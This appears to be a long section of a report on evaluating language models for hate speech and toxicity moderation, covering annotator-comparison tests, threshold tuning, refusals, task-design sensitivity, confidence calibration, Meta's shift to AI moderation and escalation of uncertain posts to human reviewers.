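### Comparing the model with one person

A score of 75% may sound poor, but it would be good if a typical annotator agreed with the others only 70% of the time. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this comparison into a formal test:

1. Set one annotator aside. For each text, calculate what share of the remaining annotators agree with the model, and what share agree with the person set aside.
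2. Calculate the share of texts on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues set ε at .1 when the annotators are crowd workers and .2 when they are experts.
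4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose a model and a crowd worker tie on 70 of 100 comments, the model does better on 12 and the worker on 18. The model's share is .82 and the worker's is .88. The gap of .06 is smaller than the allowance of .1, but with only 100 comments it could easily have fallen below the allowance by chance, so the model does not win. With the same proportions on 1,000 comments, it would win before the correction for several tests. A model can pass even though it is slightly worse than the people it replaces.

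The test provides little information about contested texts when there are only three annotators and two labels. If the two remaining annotators disagree, the model and the annotator who was set aside each match exactly one of them, so they tie. Their scores can differ only on texts where the other two agree.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. But none of the datasets was about hate speech or toxicity, and companies have since replaced the models. Passing is also harder when people disagree a lot, so a model may fail because the guidelines are unclear rather than because the model is bad.

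The original test needs the same annotators to label all the texts, which rarely happens with crowd workers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws at least three human labels per text, replaces one with the model's label, and checks how far agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%, so if human labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of .46, as in HateXplain, the mixed labels would need an alpha reliably above about .41.

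Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed the test with the default prompt, and 95 passed when each model used its best prompt. Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, because the test compares it with a typical person from the whole pool. They propose running the test separately for each group that matters.

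### People and models on Civil Comments

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compares models with human annotators on toxicity, using 1.25 million Civil Comments posts. For each post, Yue and Vance drew one annotator at random and compared that person's label with the majority label of the others. They compared the models' labels with the majority label of all annotators.

| Labeller | Comments flagged | Toxic comments caught | Non-toxic comments flagged | Kappa |
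|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 10.0% | 59.5% | 6.5% | .43 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22.3% | 65.1% | 18.8% | .25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27.1% | 74.5% | 23.2% | .23 |
| Sonnet, limited to the majority's flag rate | 7.5% | 38.2% | 5.0% | .33 |
| Detoxify-unbiased, a trained classifier, at the same flag rate | 7.6% | 73.2% | 2.2% | .71 |

The first row shows that a perfect score is a misleading standard. An ordinary person misses four in ten of the comments that most others call toxic. Haiku catches slightly more of them, but only about 22% of its flags match the majority, compared with about 39% of the person's.

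The models do poorly partly because they flag too many comments. Yue and Vance therefore had Sonnet rate a sample of comments from 0 to 100 and counted only the highest-rated ones as flagged, so that it flagged as often as the majority did. This raised its kappa from .23 to .33, the best result for any language model in the study but still below a single person's .43.

The trained classifier's .71 doesn't mean it judges toxicity better than people do. It learned from Civil Comments labels, probably including those for many of these comments, so it had an unusually good chance to learn what this crowd's majority would say. The person was only giving an opinion, and the reference was also less reliable because most comments had just three other annotators.

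Comparing overall scores can also hide a systematic error. Among comments that the majority called non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" or a related form and 51% of those with four or more such words. For one person, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

To check that the word "you" was itself responsible, Yue and Vance replaced it with "they" in 24,116 comments. Haiku then flagged 15.8% of all non-toxic comments, down from 18.8%. The error matters because replies deeper in a thread address other people more often. Haiku's labels show toxicity rising with each level of reply, while the human labels show a slight fall. A platform relying on Haiku would wrongly conclude that its discussions become more toxic as they go on and remove too many ordinary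 replies.

A model that agrees more with people doesn't necessarily distort results less. When Yue and Vance limited seven language models to the majority's flag rate, Sonnet had the highest kappa but also exaggerated the rise in toxicity the most. Comparing models with people is therefore more useful when different kinds of posts are scored separately.

### When a platform has one rule

One objection to all these methods is that a platform must enforce one rule, whatever its users think of it. If the rule bans insults, a model should remove an insult even if most people would leave it up.

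There is good reason not to treat the Jigsaw ceiling as a limit on rule enforcement, since the Jigsaw annotators judged whether a comment was likely to make someone leave a discussion, not whether it broke a platform's policy. But people can still disagree about what a written rule means. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of one Reddit forum whose moderators disagreed with each other on 29% of removed posts. Another study they cite found that giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve agreement.

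A platform can separate the two kinds of disagreement by asking annotators separately whether a post breaks the rule and whether it should be removed. The votes below are invented examples for a rule that bans insults.

| Post | Breaks the rule | Should come down | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're a clown" | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | People understand the rule but many dislike it |
| Sarcastic praise for someone's intelligence | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | The rule doesn't make clear whether sarcasm counts |

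A model that removes the first post is enforcing the rule correctly, although most people disagree with the result. If the platform wants a different outcome, it should change the rule and then retest the model. For the second post, neither answer is clearly an error until the platform decides whether the rule covers sarcasm.

*ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about the reasoning behind toxic comments, sorts its annotators' disagreements by cause. Some came from plain errors. In others, both answers were correct, or the disagreement followed from an earlier one, as might happen when two people name different targets because they interpreted the comment differently. Counting all of these as differences of opinion would make a task look more divisive than it is.

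Asking people only about the rule would hide whether they accept it. Stanford HAI reports Gordon's concern that precise definitions lead annotators to suppress their real views to give the "right" answer. A platform wants those answers when it is testing enforcement, but to find out whether users will accept its decisions, it also needs people's own opinions.

Gordon and colleagues' method counts every annotator equally, so the easiest way to raise a model's score is to match the largest group's opinions. If 90% of annotators belong to one group and a model's decisions match all of their opinions but only half of everyone else's, its overall agreement is 95%. Reporting agreement separately for each group would show the 50% agreement with the remaining annotators.

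## Fixing the prompt and the decision threshold

A benchmark score describes a model together with a prompt, an answer format and, if the model returns scores, a threshold for flagging a text. Adding a definition to the prompt or changing only the answer format can change many answers. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, asked the decision model Laya which of 14,123 HateXplain posts were offensive. When Laya had to choose between two labels, it caught 6% of the offensive posts. When it gave a probability instead, and they flagged every post above .5, it caught 70%. Jev caught over 90% in both formats.

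### Moving the threshold

Suppose a model scores each of 1,000 posts between 0 and 1, and 100 of them are hateful. The numbers below are invented.

| Lowest score flagged | Posts flagged | Hateful posts caught | Precision | Recall | F1, hateful class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .9 | 50 | 40 | .80 | .40 | .53 |
| .7 | 100 | 65 | .65 | .65 | .65 |
| .5 | 160 | 80 | .50 | .80 | .62 |
| .3 | 270 | 90 | .33 | .90 | .49 |

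Lowering the threshold catches more hateful posts, but precision usually falls because the added posts are less clearly hateful. Many systems use .5 by default, which isn't necessarily the best choice. Another model with an F1 of .63 at its own best threshold would have a higher F1 than this model at .5, but a lower one than this model at .7.

Paschalides and colleagues chose thresholds for three decision models using 200 labelled texts per dataset, kept separate from the test texts. Laya's macro-F1 on HateXplain rose from .733 to .795, overtaking GPT-6 Sol's .776. But Sol returned only a label, so it had no threshold to tune and did not benefit from the labelled texts. A fairer comparison would use the same texts to choose between several prompts for Sol.

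Tuning raised seven of the nine scores and lowered the other two by a point or less. A threshold that suits 200 texts may not suit the rest, especially if few of the 200 are hateful. On a platform where 1% of posts are hateful, a random sample of 200 would contain about two.

Tuning the threshold also accounts for some of the gains from splitting a definition into separate questions. Separate questions raised Laya's score on HateXplain to .775, but tuning the threshold raised it more. Separate questions significantly beat the tuned threshold in only one of the nine comparisons.

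Choosing a threshold on the test texts gives each model its best-case score. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* did this because the original HateBench paper didn't report its thresholds. F1 hardly changed over a wide range of thresholds for some detectors, such as TweetHate, but dropped sharply outside a narrow range for HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain.

The best threshold overall can work badly for a particular group. With the new thresholds, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones, many of which simply contained the word "gay". The problem didn't appear in the original paper's results, so the researchers attribute it to their new thresholds.

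F1 can improve when a model gets worse at distinguishing offensive posts from normal ones. When Mazzoni and Failla added five similar, labelled posts to Laya's prompt and again asked for a probability, its F1 on HateXplain rose from .573 to .593, but its ROC AUC fell from .604 to .515, barely better than chance. Laya was now flagging 97% of the posts, and flagging all of them would have given the same F1.

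Evaluators can compare models fairly by tuning all of them on the same texts outside the test set. They can also set the thresholds so that every model flags the same share of posts, as Yue and Vance did, or catches the same share of hateful ones. But no threshold can make up for a model's poor ranking of posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall on tweets. GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision, partly because hateful tweets are rare.

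### Refusals and unusable answers

A model may refuse to judge a post, or answer in a form that the evaluator's software can't read. Some researchers leave such posts out of the score, but a platform still has to handle them. Suppose a model refuses to judge 20 of 100 hateful posts and 20 of 900 others, and flags 64 hateful posts and 36 others among the rest. If the refusals are left out, the model catches 80% of hateful posts. A platform that removed only the flagged posts would catch 64%. One that also removed the refused posts would catch 84%, but would wrongly remove 56 posts instead of 36.

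| How the evaluator treats the 40 refusals | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | .64 | .80 |
| Counts them as not flagged | .64 | .64 |
| Counts them as flagged | .60 | .84 |

The evaluator should score refusals according to what the platform would do with the unanswered posts. If the platform would leave them up, recall is .64, not .80. If it would send them to human reviewers, the evaluator should report the refusal rate separately, because refusals add to the reviewers' work.

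Models can refuse often, and the posts they refuse are not a random sample. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts in inoffensive language. Refusal rates were between 3% and 17% on Davidson's tweets but reached 33% on HateXplain, probably because its posts name more social groups. Models may refuse less often when they only have to classify a post. But if they refuse the same kinds of posts, leaving out refusals would remove many of the posts that matter most in a hate speech test.

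Unreadable answers are mostly a problem with very small models. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters gave them 9–10% of the time when asked about explicit hate speech, while the rate for 16 other models was close to zero. Such answers can also be more common for hateful texts. GPT-5-mini, the judge in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, gave 124 invalid labels on the new texts. The researchers labelled those texts by hand and found that 56% were hateful, compared with about 31% of the whole set. Replacing invalid labels by hand is reasonable when building a dataset, but in a test of the model, invalid answers shouldn't count in its favour.

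### The same tweets under twelve task designs

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, measured how much labels depend on ordinary choices about how to present the task. Seven models labelled 3,000 of Davidson's tweets for both offensive language and hate speech. The definitions stayed the same, while the researchers varied three things:

- **Order of questions:** the model judged offensive language and then hate speech in one request, judged them in the opposite order, or judged them in separate requests.
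- **Tweets per request:** one or six.
- **Confidence:** the model gave only labels, or also a confidence score from 0% to 100% for each label.

These choices give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 task designs, and each model labelled all the tweets three times under each design. A researcher could reasonably choose any of them. Sending six tweets at a time, for example, cut costs by about 76%.

The next table shows agreement as kappa. The rows for individual models are averages, and the last row gives the medians for all seven.

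| Model | Between runs of one design | Between designs | With the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | .93 | .84 | .59 |
| Llama 4 | .97 | .77 | .50 |
| Mistral Large 3 | .92 | .68 | .47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .46 | .35 | .34 |
| All seven models | .91 | .76 | .54 |

Llama 4 repeated its answers almost perfectly under a fixed design but changed many of them when the design changed. An evaluator who only reran the same test would miss these changes. Random variation between runs explains little of the drop in consistency, because Reiter and colleagues compared designs using each model's most frequent answer over three runs.

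The design also affects how closely a model appears to agree with people. Mistral Large 3's kappa with the human majority ranged from .22 to .60, and GPT-5.4's from .50 to .66. These ranges cover both kinds of label, so part of the spread may arise because one kind is harder to match. Still, the ranges overlap, so a test that used a different design for each model could put Mistral Large 3 ahead.

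Of the same 3,000 tweets, the share labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and design. GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% as hate speech on average, and GPT-4o mini labelled 39.8%.

The same design change could shift two models' results in opposite directions. Sending six tweets at a time raised the share labelled as hate speech by 11.0 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 8.8 for Mistral Large 3, but lowered it by 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. A correction designed for one model could therefore make another's estimates worse.

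### How large the uncertainty is

Reiter and colleagues call the variation caused by the choice of model and task design "instrument uncertainty" and compare it with sampling error, which comes from labelling only 3,000 tweets. The table shows how the uncertainty in the estimated share of hate speech grows as each source is added. The margins and design effects in each row include the sources in the rows above.

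| Source added | Standard deviation from this source (points) | 95% margin of error (points) | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tweets | 0.86 | ±1.7 | 1.0 |
| Repeated runs | 0.38 | ±1.8 | 1.2 |
| Task design | 5.72 | ±11.4 | 45.5 |
| Choice of model | 6.93 | ±17.7 | 110.6 |

The design effect is the total variance divided by the variance from sampling alone. The margin of error grows with the square root of the variance, so a design effect of 110.6 makes the margin about 10.5 times as wide. The estimate from 3,000 tweets is about as uncertain as one from 27 tweets would be if sampling were the only source of error. Labelling more tweets with the same model and design wouldn't reveal this extra uncertainty. For offensive language, the final design effect is 76.7.

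The design effect of 110.6 depends on the number of tweets, so it isn't a fixed property of language models. With 300 tweets, it would be only about 12 because sampling error would be larger, even though the model and design would matter just as much. The margin of ±17.7 points is easier to interpret. It applies to someone who could have picked any of these models, while ±11.4 is more relevant to someone who has already chosen one.

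Including Llama 3.1 8B, an old and unusually inconsistent model, probably widens both margins. But the study left out Claude and Gemini, kept the wording of the instructions fixed and didn't test worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. Varying these could add uncertainty.

### Human labels also depend on the questions

People's answers also change with the form of the task. Reiter and colleagues reanalysed 44,900 human ratings of the same tweets, collected with five versions of the labelling task. None asked for confidence scores, so the researchers compared them with the six model designs that didn't either.

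| Label | Standard deviation between human versions (points) | Standard deviation between model designs (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 3.3 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Hate speech | 2.7 | 5.1 | 1.9 |

The ratios show that some instability is normal in human labels and that it was larger for these models under these designs. However, Reiter and colleagues caution that the people and the models received different versions of the task. The ratios therefore can't establish that models are inherently 1.4 or 1.9 times as sensitive as people.

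Testing a task on people also doesn't predict how a model will respond to it. Asking about offensive language and hate speech together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 percentage points, but raised the share that models called offensive by 2.7 points.

### Why stated confidence is not enough

Researchers would have less need to check several designs if a model's stated confidence showed which labels to trust. To test this, Reiter and colleagues measured the average gap between a model's confidence and how often people agreed with its labels. If a model reports 90% confidence in each of 100 labels and people agree with 70 of them, the gap is 20 percentage points.

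| Agreement with | Gap, offensive language (points) | Gap, hate speech (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Another run of the same design | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| The same model under another design | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| The human majority | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| One human annotator | 21.8 | 16.3 |

A model's confidence was a better predictor of whether it would repeat its answer than of whether people would agree with it. Its confidence can be high even when it is consistently wrong.

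Reiter and colleagues conclude that a model's confidence can't replace a comparison of designs, but their results suggest that it can help find unstable labels. In pairs of tweets where only one hate speech label changed between designs, GPT-5.4 was less confident about the tweet whose label changed roughly 93% of the time, compared with 68% for Llama 3.1 8B. Even GPT-5.4's confidence scores can't show which of two conflicting labels is correct, or whether another design would raise or lower the overall estimate.

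Asking for confidence also changed the labels, raising the share of tweets labelled offensive by an average of 2.3 points and lowering the share labelled as hate speech by an average of 1.0. The hate speech average is misleading because Llama 3.1 8B's share fell by 12.3 points, while the average for the other six models rose by about 0.9.

The confidence scores depended on the format. Sending six tweets at a time lowered average confidence in the offensive-language labels by 6.6 points. If a platform sent every post with confidence below 80% to a reviewer, changing the number of posts per request could change which posts reviewers saw.

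Some systems return a separate confidence value with each decision, but these values aren't always useful either. On 3,689 posts from Bluesky, with five labelled examples in the prompt, Mazzoni and Failla found that Jev was 87% accurate overall and 94% accurate when its confidence was at least .8. Laya was 66% accurate overall but only 63% when its confidence was that high.

### Asking for several judgments at once

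Ferrara (2026), in *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, found a related problem in a study of comments from Singapore in English, Chinese and Malay. The aim was to identify whether each comment was hateful, what threat it described and which moral values it appealed to. Ferrara reports that asking for all three in one prompt biased the model towards answering "hate" and inflated the estimated share of hateful comments. The questions about threats and moral values may have implied that the comments were hateful.

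The study therefore asked the model about hate first, then asked the other questions separately, and only about comments classified as hateful. The first prompt listed things that don't count as hate, such as neutral mentions of a group and counter-speech. A comment counted as hateful only if the model called it hateful under two differently worded prompts. This reduces false alarms, but it can also miss hateful comments that the model flags under only one prompt.

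Ferrara doesn't give the size of the effect, and Reiter and colleagues' results suggest that it varies by model. Asking about offensive language and then hate speech in one request, rather than in separate requests, raised the hate speech share by 11.7 points for Mistral Large 3 but lowered it by 5.5 points for GPT-4o mini. Separating the questions is a sensible precaution, but it won't always lower the estimate.

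The choice of model also had a large effect in Singapore. On 89 comments labelled by a person, Microsoft's Phi-4 had a precision of .91 and found every hateful comment. A DeepSeek model had a precision of .95 and a recall of .44. At those rates, Phi-4 would flag about 110 comments as hateful for every 100 that are, while the DeepSeek model would flag about 46. Ferrara therefore emphasises comparisons, such as which groups are attacked most in each language, over the total amount of hate. These comparisons are more reliable than totals only if the model and prompt affect all the languages and groups in the same way.

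### A minimum check

Reiter and colleagues recommend running at least two reasonable task designs with the same model on the same texts. An evaluator can combine this with checks on thresholds and refusals:

1. Record the model version, full prompt, number of texts per request, answer format, temperature, threshold and date.
2. Choose thresholds for all the models on the same labelled texts, and keep those texts out of the test.
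3. Run the planned design twice, then at least one reasonable alternative, such as one text per request instead of six.
4. For each run, report the share of texts flagged, precision and recall. Count how many individual answers changed between runs.
5. Report the share of refusals and unreadable answers, and score them according to what the platform would do with those posts.
6. Repeat the check for every model under consideration.

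If two models swap ranks when the design changes, the evaluator can recommend one only for a particular design. Testing two designs may reveal that the results depend on the design, but it can't show the full extent of the variation. Anyone estimating how much hate speech a platform contains should try more designs and report the range of results. The extra runs need not cost much, since Reiter and colleagues paid between $3 and $14, depending on the design, to label 3,000 tweets three times with GPT-5.4.

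## Judging whether a model is fit for a live platform

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would introduce more advanced AI systems to moderate content across its apps and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes these systems as built on large language models. By June, language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. For some kinds of content, Meta wanted AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks by the end of the year.

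Meta maintains that the new systems do better than people. In November, it told the Guardian that in its latest tests they made 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more actual violations (full statement quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). The June reports had already given the same two figures, which The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* attributes to tests since March.

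Meta employees gave the Guardian a different account, and one called the situation "really a mess". They said the AI systems handle nuance poorly, especially outside English, and often take down posts that should stay up, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Layoffs have cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), another summary of the Guardian's story.

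The employees' complaints and Meta's figures could both be accurate, since a system can make fewer mistakes on average and still do badly in some languages. But the complaints don't include error counts. The main outside figure is from Repro Uncensored, a group that recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times as many per month. These numbers don't show how many takedowns were mistakes or whether AI made the decisions. They could also have risen because more people reported takedowns to the group, and more than two of the six months came before Meta's March announcement.

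There is no evidence that poor benchmark design caused any of these failures. Other possible causes are staff cuts, a hurried rollout, unclear policies and software faults. Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had briefly more than doubled its wrongful removals in late 2025. Meta has also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, according to heise, so results for one model may not apply to the other.

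### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

Meta didn't define "mistake" in its statement. The word may mean a wrongful removal, which Meta tracks separately in *False Positive Volume* (2025). But if missed violations also count as mistakes, wrongful removals could have increased.

Suppose human reviewers judge 10,000 posts, of which 2,000 break the rules. They catch 1,400 of these and wrongly remove 156 other posts, so their precision is 90%, close to the figure for Facebook in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). The table shows two possible sets of results for an AI system, either of which would fit Meta's claims.

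| | Violations found | Violations missed | Wrongful removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 1,400 | 600 | 156 |
| AI, if only wrongful removals are mistakes | 1,540 | 460 | 136 |
| AI, if missed violations are mistakes too | 1,540 | 460 | 198 |

In the last row, the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes in total, but it wrongly removes 27% more posts than the human reviewers did.

To interpret the figures, an outsider would also need answers to these questions:

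- Who set the correct answers? According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before using it. If those reviewers set the answers here, the people whom the AI beat were probably less experienced. The Decoder reports that Meta trained the models on past human decisions, so they may also have learned habits that the reference labels share.
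- Which posts did the test include? The early results that Meta published in March concern scams, impersonation, stolen accounts and sexual solicitation, but not hate speech. For sexual solicitation, Meta reported over 60% fewer mistakes, so results probably vary a lot between policies.
- Which languages did it include? Meta's new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. But covering a language doesn't guarantee accuracy in it, and a test made up mostly of English posts could hide poor results elsewhere.
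- Did contested posts count? For its public precision figures, Meta sometimes has two people label a post and a third break any tie. This keeps contested posts in the test but treats them like clear ones. Meta hasn't said whether the comparison with humans used the same method.

Changes in labelling also affect what Meta reports about its live platforms. Its estimate of the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes the rise to changes in reviewer training and review procedures, which affected how people labelled the samples. Meta also plans to use AI to help measure prevalence. If the AI used for measurement misses the same violations as the AI used for removal, the published figures will omit them too.

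### Different verdicts on the same sentences

A buyer can compare moderation systems without reference labels by giving them the same texts. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) did this with seven systems: OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, Perspective, and four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3).

Fasching and Lelkes built 958,500 hateful sentences by combining the word "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase and, in most cases, a call for hostility or harm. Each group therefore appeared in the same 7,668 sentences. They also built about 380,000 positive or neutral sentences, for a total of over 1.3 million. They left out a definition of hate speech to see how each system applied the term by default.

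The table gives six systems' average scores, from 0 to 1, for the hateful sentences about two groups.

| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | .943 | .970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | .646 | .711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .538 | .642 |
| Perspective | .508 | .588 |
| GPT-4o | .464 | .588 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | .417 | .814 |

OpenAI's service gave the lowest scores of the six systems to sentences about "woke people" but the second-highest to the same sentences about Christians. A platform therefore can't correct for differences between systems just by treating one as stricter than another.

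Comparing scores alone doesn't show whether two services would make the same decision, because they can flag texts at different thresholds. The results suggest that Mistral's service flags texts that score above about .63 and OpenAI's flags those that score above about .40, so only OpenAI's would flag a text that scored .5 on both.

Some of the largest differences between systems were on positive sentences. For otherwise complimentary sentences containing anti-Black slurs, Claude's average scores were between .855 and .998, depending on the slur, while those of OpenAI's service were between .018 and .142. For positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, Mistral's service averaged above .99 and OpenAI's averaged .03. Either score for the Klan sentences could be correct, depending on whether a platform's policy covers support for hateful organisations.

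Once a platform has settled on one policy, it can use disagreement between models to find a minimum number of errors without labeling any posts. Suppose two models give opposite answers on 30 of 100 posts. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of those 30 posts, so at least one model must make 15 or more errors.

But the comparison can't show which model is better or reveal errors that both models make. It also doesn't show how often the systems would disagree about real posts, which are more varied than these constructed sentences and often depend on context. Some of the disagreement may come from the missing definition. The systems were most consistent about sexual orientation and least consistent about education and special interests such as animal rights, which many hate speech policies don't protect. Giving every system the same policy might narrow these differences.

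The models are also old, and current ones may agree more. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the systems' answers with human judgments. This should help show which systems come closest to people's views, but not which best follow a particular platform's rules.

### What a consensus-only test could hide

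A platform that tests models only on clear posts won't see the agreement gap, which is the drop in accuracy on posts people disagree about. It could then choose a model that does well in the test but badly in live use. The table separates what researchers have observed from what is only inferred about such a platform.

| Possible failure | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Removing counter-speech and reclaimed slurs | In 2020, Perspective flagged 84% of HateCheck's sentences that quote hate speech to denounce it | If annotators disagree about such posts, filtering removes them and hides the wrongful removals |
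| Missing implicit abuse | Trolling was about twice as common in disputed Reddit moderation cases as in undisputed ones | A filtered test contains too little veiled abuse to show that a model misses it |
| Making more errors about some groups | Hy4 missed more attacks on women than on other groups | If annotators disagree more about posts on one group, filtering hides more of the model's errors about that group |
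| Automating borderline decisions | Language models gave highly consistent answers even on tweets that split annotators three to two | The platform trusts the model's confidence too much and lets it decide close cases alone |

None of these studies followed a model from a consensus-only test to a live platform, so the last column remains a prediction. HateCheck is an important exception to the first prediction. It is also filtered for agreement, yet it exposed Perspective's problem with counter-speech. Its examples, however, were deliberately written to be clear. The risk is greater when benchmark makers filter real posts, in which a slur can be an insult or a friendly greeting depending on who is speaking.

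A calculation shows how the fourth failure could happen. Suppose a platform lets a model act alone whenever its confidence is above 90%. In a consensus-only test, 96% of these decisions are correct. On the live platform, 30% of them concern contested posts, where the model matches the majority only 65% of the time. Its overall accuracy on these decisions is 0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.65 ≈ 0.87. The error rate is 13% instead of the expected 4%, and no human reviews these posts.

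### Sending uncertain posts to people

Many platforms could reduce such errors by letting a model decide only the posts it is likely to get right and sending the rest to human reviewers. The two kinds of post are hard to tell apart. A model's stated confidence is an imperfect guide because, as Reiter and colleagues found, it is a better predictor of whether the model will repeat its answer than of whether people will agree with it.

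Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tried using disagreement among several copies of one model instead. They gave each of five copies of GPT-5.4 Nano a different priority: preventing harm, considering context, applying community norms, protecting free expression or following the law. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove a comment and explained its decision. Another program then measured how similar in meaning the five explanations were.

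Wawer and Chudziak counted the copies as agreeing if at least four of the five made the same decision. They tested the method on 1,000 comments from Measuring Hate Speech and compared the results with how much the human annotators' ratings varied, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Copies' decisions | Copies' explanations | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Similar | 127 | .81 |
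| Different | Different | 635 | .73 |
| Same | Similar | 41 | .59 |
| Same | Different | 197 | .34 |

The researchers expected comments in the first row to need human judgment most, because the copies had identified the same things but weighed them differently. People did disagree most about these comments. One commenter, for example, complained that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying what others had built. The copies focused on harm and community norms recommended removing the comment, while those focused on free expression and the law recommended keeping it. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that missing context could also explain the split, since it's unclear who "these people" are.

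They also suggest automating decisions when the copies agree for similar reasons, but the results support this proposal less well. People disagreed more about those comments than about the ones where the copies agreed for different reasons. Only 41 comments were in the "same, similar" group, so the proposal needs a larger test before any platform relies on it.

Wawer and Chudziak mainly tested whether the method could pick out the quarter of comments that people disagreed about most, and they compared it with six alternatives.

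| Signal used to choose comments for review | ROC AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and explanations combined, as above | .72 | .59 |
| Classifier trained on 200 comments with known human disagreement | .73 | .56 |
| Differences between the explanations alone | .68 | .51 |
| Variation in meaning across ten answers | .67 | .51 |
| Split between the five decisions | .66 | .50 |
| Consistency of ten answers from one copy | .64 | .49 |
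| One copy's stated confidence | .61 | .47 |

Sending every comment to a reviewer would give an F1 of .40, so all the signals are of some use. The combined method modestly outperforms the others that need no human labels. Wawer and Chudziak found a similar lead with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and MiniMax M3, but it disappeared when they gave all five copies the same prompt. The benefit therefore seems to come from giving the copies different priorities, not just from asking five times.

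### The cost in reviewer time

Wawer and Chudziak didn't measure reviewers' time, but their counts allow a rough estimate. The copies disagreed on 762 of the 1,000 comments. Sending all of these to people would leave the model only 238 to decide, and couldn't give an F1 above .49. The reported .59 is possible only if people review far fewer comments.

If only the 127 comments in the first row go to reviewers, an F1 of .59 means that about 111 of them are among the 250 most divisive. The other 139 divisive comments would get no human review. At an assumed 30 seconds each, reviewing 127 comments would take just over an hour, and reviewing 762 more than six. The share needing review would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, which contains more plainly harmless posts. The platform would also have to pay for five model answers per comment.

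Human disagreement is also an imperfect target, because reviewers are most useful where they would make a better decision than the model, and those aren't necessarily the posts that divide annotators. When annotators disagree because a rule is vague, one reviewer's answer only adds another opinion, and the platform would do better to clarify the rule. A reviewer who can see the conversation may quickly settle a post that divided annotators because they couldn't see it. Wawer and Chudziak call for a study of actual escalation that compares decision quality and review time before anyone claims the method is ready for use.

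No method of this kind catches errors on posts the model classifies with high confidence. A platform therefore also needs people to check a random sample of the decisions the model makes alone, including decisions to leave posts up.

### The Oversight Board and EFF

Outside bodies have started to ask for evidence about these systems. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced a research project in October that will produce guidance for all companies that moderate with language models. The Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions and recommends changes, has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system.

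The Board thinks language models could reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations, improve moderation in languages with little training data and reduce psychological harm to reviewers. Its concerns include bias, invented outputs, difficulty with sarcasm and coded language, and whether the systems can protect human rights in a crisis. It has called for independent oversight during the transition and for the data needed to assess performance accurately.

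In its October announcement, the Board asks the public how platforms should route posts to human reviewers, handle appeals, and test and audit these systems. It has not yet endorsed particular answers. Its access to Meta's system should help it ask more precise questions than outsiders can, but that access is confidential, so other researchers may be unable to check its conclusions.

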